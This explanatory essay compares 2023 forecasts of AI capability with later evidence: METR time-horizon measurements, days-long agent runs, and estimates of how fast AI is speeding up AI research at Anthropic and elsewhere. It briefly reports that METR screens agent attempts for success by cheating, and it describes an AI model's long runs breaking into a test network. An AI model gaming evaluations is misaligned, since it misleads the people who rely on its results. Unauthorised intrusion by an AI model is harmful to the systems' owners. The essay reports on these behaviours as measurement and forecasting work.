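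Suppose the kit takes 300 steps and a robot gets each one right 99% of the time, with no way to repair a mistake. It would finish about one car in 20. That rate would be far too low for a factory, but a developer with enough kits could still produce the one success that the question requires.

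## How long a model can work without help

Steinhardt guessed that GPT-2030 would run for several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or redirect it, whereas the models of 2023 got stuck after a few thousand tokens. At the human rate, 3,000 tokens is six minutes of thought. "Several days" could mean three working days (24 hours of thought) or three full days (72 hours). The shorter reading fits better with his remark that a person would have to step in every several hours, because a model running at five times human speed does 24 hours of thinking in about five hours. Growth from six minutes to 24 hours in seven years means doubling every 10 or 11 months. The best available measure of autonomy has grown much faster.

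### Ngo's scale and Kokotajlo's reply

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, proposed ranking AI by the length of task at which it can match people. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) called a system a "t-AGI" (for artificial general intelligence) if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts, but not the system, are limited to time t. A one-minute AGI would have to answer questions about a short text, and a one-hour AGI would have to sit exams and do most tasks in office jobs. A one-day AGI would have to negotiate business deals and develop new apps, and a one-month AGI would have to found a startup or write an operating system.

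Ngo thought the models of 2023 were one-second AGIs and close to one-minute AGIs. He expected longer tasks to be much harder because even people struggle to stay coherent over time, and a model that runs for longer drifts further from the situations in its training. Training on long tasks also takes more computation and calendar time, so developers can collect less data. His "very haphazard" guess was that the length of task models could handle would grow tenfold every year and a half. Counting a day as 10,000 seconds, he estimated that coherent work over several days was six or seven years away, which almost exactly matched Steinhardt's forecast.

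Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* project, disagreed. In a comment under Steinhardt's forecast, he predicted that once a model could work reliably for a subjective day on many kinds of task, it would very rapidly learn to work for weeks, months and years. He expected skill at long tasks to carry over to longer ones, and models that good to speed up AI research. He guessed that t would rise from 5 seconds in 2023 to 2,000 seconds (33 minutes) in 2026 and infinity in 2027. He took Ngo's view to imply 100 seconds in 2026 and 50,000 seconds (14 hours) in 2030. Kokotajlo conceded that the two views' predictions would not differ much until it was nearly too late to act on the difference.

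Another commenter objected that the kind of task matters as much as how long it takes a person. Summarizing a 10,000-page book and designing a new kind of laser sensor might both take a month, but the commenter expected language models to manage the first soon and the second never. Ngo agreed that models would manage some one-month tasks before others, but thought the gaps would be shorter than people would otherwise expect.

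Ngo's predictions for the end of 2025 were partly right. He expected that models would be able to write whole apps on their own and that the best people would still be better at pursuing a plan over several days, and he was right about both. He also thought it more likely than not that models would beat anyone at any computer task an office worker can do in ten minutes. But on OSWorld, where most tasks are shorter than that, the best model of September 2025 still trailed the students tested for comparison.

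### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures something close to Ngo's t, though mainly for software. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, has called this measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes.

The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. One task, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, is to speed up a Python program by using a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so people who give up don't affect the result. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts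 as a two-hour task, because the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4 is 2.

Next, METR gives an agent the same tasks, with six attempts at each, and reviewers look for attempts that succeeded by cheating. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the last step, which is to fit a logistic curve, a smooth S-shape, to the agent's successes and failures. If t is the time a task takes people, h is the 50% time horizon and b is the steepness of the curve, then

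chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Suppose an agent solves 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. A curve with h = 2 hours and b = 1 fits these results exactly. At half an hour, t/h is 0.25 and the formula gives 1/1.25, or 80%. At eight hours, t/h is 4 and the formula gives 1/5, or 20%. This agent's 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is half an hour.

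Real curves of success rate against task length can be flatter. METR first measured GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), a ratio of 5.5 instead of 4.

A 50% horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would not have helped with the tasks it always failed, and something other than length must have made them hard.

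### Difficulty and running time

A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent runs. Agents typically complete tasks several times faster than people do, so a model might finish a 12-hour task in two or three hours. Running time can also be much longer than the horizon. An agent could spend a week on a thousand unrelated one-hour problems, and METR would still count each as a one-hour task.

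Steinhardt projected how long a model could work before it needed help, so METR's figures can't directly confirm his projection. The two quantities are related, because hard tasks usually involve many steps that depend on earlier ones, and a model that gets stuck after six minutes of thought can't finish them. But a model that fails half of its three-day tasks would still need help with many of them.

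### From minutes to 27 hours

The table gives METR's 50% horizons, with 95% confidence intervals where available. Figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's early 2026 revision of its estimates.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
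| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| Best public models, new tasks | November 2026 | up to 27 hours | |

The last row comes from a harder set of tasks that METR introduced in November, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Joining it to the rows above would be a mistake, because it would suggest that growth slowed sharply after February, even though the main change may have been in the tasks.

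From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. For models since 2023, METR's revised estimate of the doubling time is 4.3 months, and the November report gives 3.6 months. The lower November figure doesn't necessarily mean that growth is still accelerating, because the revised estimate for models since 2024 was even shorter, at about 2.9 months.

Growth sped up around the time developers began training models to reason at length. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated the new pace at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing spending. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, when the doubling time of 3.6 months still amounted to tenfold a year.

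Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. After Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and thought agents were unlikely to still be failing half of 24-hour tasks by December. Her first forecast has held up better than she expected, since METR's 27 hours is close to her original median, though the old tasks might have given a much higher figure.

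### When the trend would reach weeks

Going from 27 hours to T hours takes log₂(T/27) doublings, so reaching four working weeks, or 160 hours, takes 2.6. The table starts from November 2026 and applies each of METR's three rates.

| Target | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | March 2027 | February 2027 | January 2027 |
| 160 hours (four working weeks) | May 2028 | October 2027 | August 2027 |
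| 2,000 hours (a working year) | July 2030 | February 2029 | October 2028 |

Even at the slowest rate, models would complete half of METR's week-long tasks more than three years before Steinhardt's date. They would reach tasks lasting a working year at about the time he expected them to reach tasks lasting several days.

Kokotajlo predicted that growth would speed up sharply, and if he is right, these dates are too late. METR compared an exponential curve with a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, and found that the exponential fitted much better. But that test used models released up to March 2025, before most of the recent growth. Kokotajlo expected the jump in 2027, so his prediction has not failed yet.

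### Few long tasks and uncertain times

The estimates for the strongest models are the least certain. In METR's revised suite, 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. According to Cotra, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks above eight hours at least some of the time, which left few tasks that could show the upper limit of its abilities. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. The choice of tasks also affects the estimates for weaker models. GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, when METR revised the suite.

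The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with uncertainty in those times included. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. An error as large as the usual spread between people could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, which would put METR's latest figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. METR would also have underestimated growth if it gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, because those tasks would look shorter than they are.

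Another objection is that doublings of the time horizon don't all require the same improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was above it, so some of the growth between them required little improvement. The objection doesn't apply to the growth since then, because difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time above 30 minutes.

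Many users also need a success rate above 50%. If the success rate of the best models of November falls as gradually with task length as GPT-5's, a 50% horizon of 27 hours implies an 80% horizon of about five hours. The same formula would give a 99% horizon of about six minutes, but it isn't reliable that far from the data. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace.

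By the 80% standard, models have not yet reached the several days that Steinhardt projected. Getting from five hours to 24 would take 2.3 more doublings, which would happen in the summer of 2027 at the most recent rate and in early 2028 at the slowest.

### The gap between benchmarks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Each has complete instructions and a clear measure of success, and requires no knowledge of a project's history. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results were substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when a program scored it.

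The people METR times are also new to each task. In METR's original 2025 paper, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a program as the people who maintained it. A model that can do work that takes a newcomer a day may therefore be doing what an experienced employee could do in only an hour or two.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes this criticism most forcefully, using data on how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google. An extrapolation from Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores implied that the best model of September 2026 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

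These ratios exaggerate the disagreement with METR, whose own November result points to an 80% horizon of around five hours, not 27. When Naam compares estimates for the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41, and newcomers' slowness could explain much of what remains. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' internal tasks were impossible. If more than one in five were, no model could reach 80% at any length. (Anthropic is missing from the comparison. It has published less of this kind of data, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).)

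A large gap remains at lower success rates too. Udinmwen reported a 46% success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks. A logistic curve through that result and the 12-minute figure crosses 50% at about 2.3 hours, less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Yet in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the 2.3-hour estimate, since an agent can complete some tasks that long and still fail most of them.

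The horizon on OpenAI's real work would have to double every 13 months to reach 24 hours at 50% success by mid-2030, which is slower than any growth METR has measured. At 80% success, it would have to double every six months, which is less certain. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. Four months is a short period, but if that pace continues, Steinhardt's guess could still be too high for dependable work on ordinary research tasks.

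METR accepts much of this criticism. It warns in its documentation that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's job. Its *Notes* include one on common misreadings of the time horizon and another on how modeling choices affect it. The tasks METR added in November are longer, and some are more open-ended.

### Judgment without quick feedback

Some of the new tasks test whether models can make good decisions when no program can check the answer. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored these and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

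METR's staff specialize in designing evaluations, so they were demanding judges, and two tasks are a small sample. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on work that is hard to score. But these results contrast sharply with those on METR's coding and optimization tasks, where models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

The likely reason, as with choosing problems in mathematics, is that developers have few checkable outcomes to train on, because a researcher who picks a new direction may not know for months whether it was a good choice. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised that models fell short on them.

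Long projects depend more on this kind of judgment. Someone fixing a bug for an hour rarely has to reconsider the goal, but someone running a month-long project must repeatedly decide what to try next, what to abandon and when the result is good enough. Extending a trend from tasks with automatic scores to projects lasting weeks assumes models will get better at these decisions too.

### Runs that last for days

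Agents already work unattended for long periods when a computer can check their progress. In December 2025, Willison had OpenAI's Codex agent translate a Python web page parser into JavaScript. He wrote in a Hacker News discussion of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that the agent worked for more than four hours, guided by a public set of 9,200 tests.

Teams of agents have worked for much longer. Cursor reported in January 2026 that its agents had spent close to a week on a web browser and written more than a million lines of code. Carlini's 16 copies of Claude spent two weeks on their C compiler and wrote 140 million tokens, about half a human-year of thought. Cotra estimates that projects like these would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured time horizons suggested.

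A model can't keep work of that length in its context. An agent writing at eight times the human rate would fill a million-token context in about four hours, or sooner if it also reads large files. When the context is nearly full, the software has the model summarize its goal, its progress and the remaining work, then starts a fresh context with that summary.

Summaries lose details, so agents also keep notes in files, such as a list of approaches that failed. They can hand a self-contained job, such as searching a long error log, to a subagent, which is another copy of the agent with its own context. The subagent returns only a short answer, so the main agent's context fills more slowly. Tests protect against errors in the summaries and notes. If an agent wrongly records that it has fixed a bug, every later session may build on the mistake until a test fails.

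Carlini's compiler took nearly 2,000 sessions, and a simple program started a new one whenever the last one ended. Steinhardt had expected models to need outside help with resets, among other things. Software now handles them, so no single chain of thought has to last for days. Each session only has to leave the project in a state that the next one can continue from.

One of AISI's hacking tests comes close to checking the 2023 guess in the units it used. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against the institute's hardened network took 15.4 hours. If the model wrote continuously at the speed of GPT-6 Astra, that equals 123 hours of human thought, or about five days without a break. Time spent waiting for tools would lower this figure, but even a quarter of it is nearly four working days. Every completed run succeeded. However, the model had an unusually clear goal and could tell at each step whether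 it had gained access to another machine.

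## From speed and copies to a datacenter full of AI researchers

Steinhardt estimated the size of GPT-2030's workforce by multiplying the number of copies by their speed and by the hours they run. He wrote mostly about what this workforce could do in mathematics, hacking and persuasion, and only briefly about AI research. Later forecasters have used the same calculation mainly for AI research, because a workforce doing that research would also be improving itself.

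### Three later scenarios

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. That October, Amodei described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, which follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In the table, the number of human-speed workers is the number of copies times their speed.

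| Forecast | Date | Copies | Speed (times human) | Human-speed workers | Expected pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, 2023 | 2030 | 300,000 | 5 | 1.5 million | No figure |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 2027 or soon after | 1 million | 100 | 100 million | At least 10 times, in AI algorithms |
| Amodei, 2024 | 2026 at the earliest | Millions | 10 to 100 | Tens or hundreds of millions | About 10 times, in biology |
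| *AI 2027* | March 2027 | Equivalent of 50,000 top coders | 30 | 1.5 million | 4 times, in AI algorithms |
| *AI 2027* | September 2027 | 300,000 | 50 | 15 million | 50 times, in AI algorithms |

Aschenbrenner commented on a draft of Steinhardt's *What will GPT 2030 look like*, and a footnote in *Situational Awareness* uses Steinhardt's rule that an operator can exchange k³ copies for one copy that runs k² times as fast. With k = 5, the rule turns 100 million copies at five times human speed into 800,000 at 125 times, which is close to Aschenbrenner's figures.

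The other two forecasts use the same reasoning but take their numbers from different sources. Amodei based his speeds on the models of 2024, which could write a page in about 20 seconds. *AI 2027* uses its own forecast of chip supply, and its projected workforce for March 2027 is the same size as Steinhardt's for 2030.

### From one artificial researcher to faster progress

Aschenbrenner and the *AI 2027* team make roughly the same argument. A company trains a model that can do an AI researcher's job. The company's chips can run a huge number of copies, each faster than a person, so it soon has the equivalent of millions of extra researchers. More researchers produce more research. The copies find better algorithms, which make the next model more capable and also cheaper to run. The next workforce is therefore larger and better, and progress speeds up again. (Amodei wrote more about what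 the copies would do for medicine and poor countries.)

Models reached the speed and number of copies Amodei described about when he said they might. Flagship models write at 8 to 11 times the speed of human thought, and OpenAI's Ultrafast tier writes at up to 90 times that speed. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had enough computing power to run at least 15 million copies of a strong open model at human speed. Those copies could not yet replace a researcher, so the argument's starting assumption is still unmet.

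Steinhardt did not expect this starting point even in 2030. He thought GPT-2030 would write the code for experiments, run them and explain the results, while people would think up good experiments and judge the results. He expected the explanations to be good because GPT-4 already explained complex topics well and companies would pay for the skill, but he warned that they might be unreliable.

This is a fair description of AI research in late 2026. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more ideas with AI (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny,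 2026) reports that researchers described "signs of life" there. Steinhardt's forecast for machine learning research has therefore come true more than three years early, and it may soon prove too conservative.

### Whether output rises in proportion

Rose Hadshar compared GPT-2030's output with that of AI researchers, as well as with Germany's labour force. She estimated that in 2023 all the world's AI researchers together did nearly 200 human-years of work a day, and that Anthropic's staff did nearly four human-months. A million copies of GPT-2030 would do about 2,500 human-years a day, more than 12 times as much as the whole field and about 7,500 times as much as Anthropic. If progress rose in proportion to the work done, the copies would make as much progress each day as Anthropic would in 20 years at its 2023 pace.

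Nobody in this debate expects that, because AI researchers learn much of what they know from experiments that take time and chips. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, worked out the consequences for computers in 1967. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest does not change, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 50 thinking, coding and analysing and 50 waiting for training runs. A model that thinks, codes and analyses at five times human speed would cut the project to 60 days. At 125 times human speed, Steinhardt's fastest setting, the project would take 50.4 days, saving another 9.6 days at five times the price per FLOP. The company would probably do better to use those chips for experiments.

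Amdahl's law gives too pessimistic an estimate because it holds the experiments fixed. Researchers with plenty of labor can test ideas on smaller models, stop hopeless runs early, choose experiments more carefully and write code that gets more out of each chip. Anthropic repeatedly tests how much each new model can speed up some training code. The resulting speed rose from about three times the original in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged* (2026). Anthropic's real training code presumably has much less room for improvement, but the test shows how labor can substitute for chips.

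Economists describe this kind of exchange with a production function. If L is research labor, C is the computation available for experiments, and both matter equally, a common form is

output = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The number ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes the square root of L times C, known as the Cobb-Douglas function. When ρ is below zero, a shortage of either input caps output. The table keeps computation fixed and multiplies only the labor. The value −0.4 is typical of estimates for workers and machinery in the wider economy.

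| Increase in labor | Progress in proportion | Cobb-Douglas | ρ = −0.4 | Amdahl's law, half the time waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 100 | 10 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 times | 10,000 | 100 | 5.3 | 2.0 |

The last three columns differ by less than a factor of two for a tenfold increase in labor, but by a factor of 50 for the workforces in the scenarios. Measurements of today's modest gains are therefore little help in predicting what millions of copies would achieve.

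The scenarios also project gains much smaller than the increase in labor. Aschenbrenner imagined more than 100,000 times as many researchers as a leading lab had in 2024, but only about ten times the progress. That is the fifth root of the increase in labor, a more cautious assumption than Cobb-Douglas. *AI 2027* projects that 300,000 copies running at 50 times human speed would make algorithms improve 50 times as fast, and it names computation for experiments as the main limit. Amodei expected millions of AI geniuses to speed up biology about tenfold, since cells and clinical trials wouldn't go any faster.

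### The dispute over computation for experiments

Tom Davidson made the best-known case against a low ceiling in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 essay for the research group Forethought. He thought computing power would eventually limit progress, but probably not until AI had sped it up a great deal. He argued that estimates from the wider economy are a poor guide because they mostly describe factories and machines, rather than extremely capable researchers who can redesign their own experiments. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments at a given level of ability.

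The strongest evidence on the other side is in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), where Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that most of the measured gain in training efficiency came from a few innovations, such as the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Researchers who tested such an idea on a small model would see only a small benefit and might abandon it. If the most valuable ideas are usually of this kind, even a million clever copies would have to wait for time on large machines to test them.

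In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure directly how easily labor and computation can replace each other in AI research, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They found that the two replaced each other easily when computation was measured by the total available for research, but hardly at all when it was measured by how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its best models. The dispute thus depends largely on how much researchers can learn from small experiments, and data from four companies is too little to settle it.

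### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published the best outside evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Its team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computation, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

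The public evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmarks' tasks give speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

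Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The choice of baseline may matter too. Epoch AI found that progress across the industry sped up when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, more than halfway through METR's comparison period, so some of the later speed-up could be a delayed effect of reasoning rather than of AI doing research. METR warned that an unusually slow stretch before late 2025 could make the increase look too large. However, METR also had scores for unreleased models, which followed the faster trend and made a single lucky jump a less likely explanation.

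METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

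Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and the analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which bears directly on the dispute over computation, but readers can't see the analysis behind that judgment.

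The outside review was still worth having, because Anthropic's public statements had been less informative. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. The company was less certain in the private version, and METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of the leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

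### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling a company's progress requires much more than doubling its researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's result. A model's ability depends on training computation and algorithm quality. Suppose each contributed half of past progress. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double, since half of 1 plus half of 3 is 2.

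Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If they combine in a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, tripling the pace of progress with the same experiments takes nine times the labor. Cotra considers progress two to three times faster, which takes four to nine times the labor. She raises her estimate for October to about ten times because faster research uses up the easiest ideas sooner, and each new idea then takes more effort.

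She compares a tenfold gain to every researcher living through ten days for each calendar day. Hiring nine assistants for each researcher would help much less, because a team of ten rarely does ten times as much useful work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls the first kind of speedup serial labor acceleration and considers it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even a fourfold gain.

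Cotra notes that her figure is close to what Anthropic's employees say. In informal Slack polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence, with good reason, since programmers in its earlier trial felt faster while AI slowed them down. People may also be reporting their speedup on the tasks AI is good at rather than on their whole job.

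Cotra's calculation also bears on the views about bottlenecks. If algorithms really are improving three times as fast, waiting for experiments can't limit the speedup to a factor of two, as it does in the Amdahl example. With ρ = −0.4, a threefold speedup would require about 22 times the labor, nearly twice the multiple that even the staff report. Both results favor a looser limit. But if METR's lower estimate of 1.4 is right, algorithms are improving only 1.8 times as fast, which is consistent with every column of the table.

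### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024, but conceded in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated what the figure might imply for research, though some of his colleagues disagreed with his analysis.

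Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI did nothing for the other half of the job. In a Cobb-Douglas model,

gain in research output per person = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

The final estimate barely changes with how easily code and other work can substitute for each other. If they substitute poorly, researchers who code faster shift time to other work, so an eightfold rise in code implies that AI made coding far more than eight times as fast. If they substitute well, researchers spend almost all day coding, and part of the rise comes from those longer hours. The two adjustments largely cancel out.

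The quality of the code matters more. In METR's trial of early 2025, programmers wrote about 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI (uncertainty range 1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic's code has grown wordier by the same factor, the real increase is 4.4-fold and the gain per researcher is 2.1-fold, compared with Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5. If half of the remaining code is also of little use, the gain falls to 1.5-fold.

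This 2.5-fold estimate is well below Cotra's tenfold. Kwa uses a rule from Greenblatt that research speeds up with the 0.55 power of labor, so 2.5 times the labor makes algorithms improve 1.7 times as fast. Averaging that with an unchanged pace for computation gives an overall pace of about 1.3 times normal, the low end of what METR thought plausible. Kwa's data ended in June and his model left out AI's help with anything except code, so the true labor figure for October could be much higher, but it would have to be four times as high to match Cotra's.

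### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up the company's progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computation and organizational investment. In an interview that The News International published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

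The two statements may be compatible. If good ideas are getting harder to find, AI's help could keep progress steady where it would otherwise have slowed, and an index of capabilities would show no change in pace. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant models not yet in the October data. But he gave no figure, and executives have reasons to make their company's technology sound impressive, so the October report deserves more weight.

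The difference between Anthropic and Google could also be real. Anthropic concentrates on coding agents and may have reorganized its research around them sooner. If so, the doubling measured at one company does not yet hold across the whole field, which would fit METR's lower estimate when it included other developers.

### How the scenarios have been graded

Amodei said that his country of geniuses could arrive in 2026 but might take much longer. By the end of 2026, models met his numbers for speed and copies and parts of his description, such as proving unsolved theorems, but not his condition that they carry out work lasting days or weeks as a smart employee would. In September, he called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

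The deadline for Aschenbrenner's main prediction has not passed. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that models would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. A public scorecard from mid-2026 listed this prediction as open and three others as on track, including his forecast of enormous spending on data centers. It graded one as wrong, his prediction that open models would fade, because the best Chinese open models were only months behind. Claude gathered much of the scorecard's evidence, and anyone who designs such a list has a lot of freedom in choosing what counts as a prediction.

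The *AI 2027* team has graded its own predictions in the most detail. It estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, an average of very uneven results. The team had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but the real leaders were within about two months of one another.

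In the AI 2027 scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Accounting for slower expected growth in computation and staff as well, the paper puts the period between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. His co-author Eli Lifland expected full automation of coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence about two years after that.

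AI's contribution to research, which matters most for the rest of the scenario, was one of the predictions that was behind. The team predicted that AI would make algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is also 1.9, but it describes overall progress, which includes the steady growth of computation. If algorithms and computation contribute equally, algorithms must be improving about 2.8 times as fast, or 2.4 times counting only the part METR credits to AI. That would put Anthropic ahead of the scenario, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the lead at several months. At the 1.4 that METR found across all developers, progress would be slightly behind the scenario.

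The finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Cotra thinks it points to much earlier dates than the *AI 2027* team's. She calculates that superintelligence could follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls that extrapolation naive. For the acceleration to compound, each improvement in AI must speed up researchers enough to more than offset harder problems and limited computing power for experiments. So far there is only one year of data, from one company.
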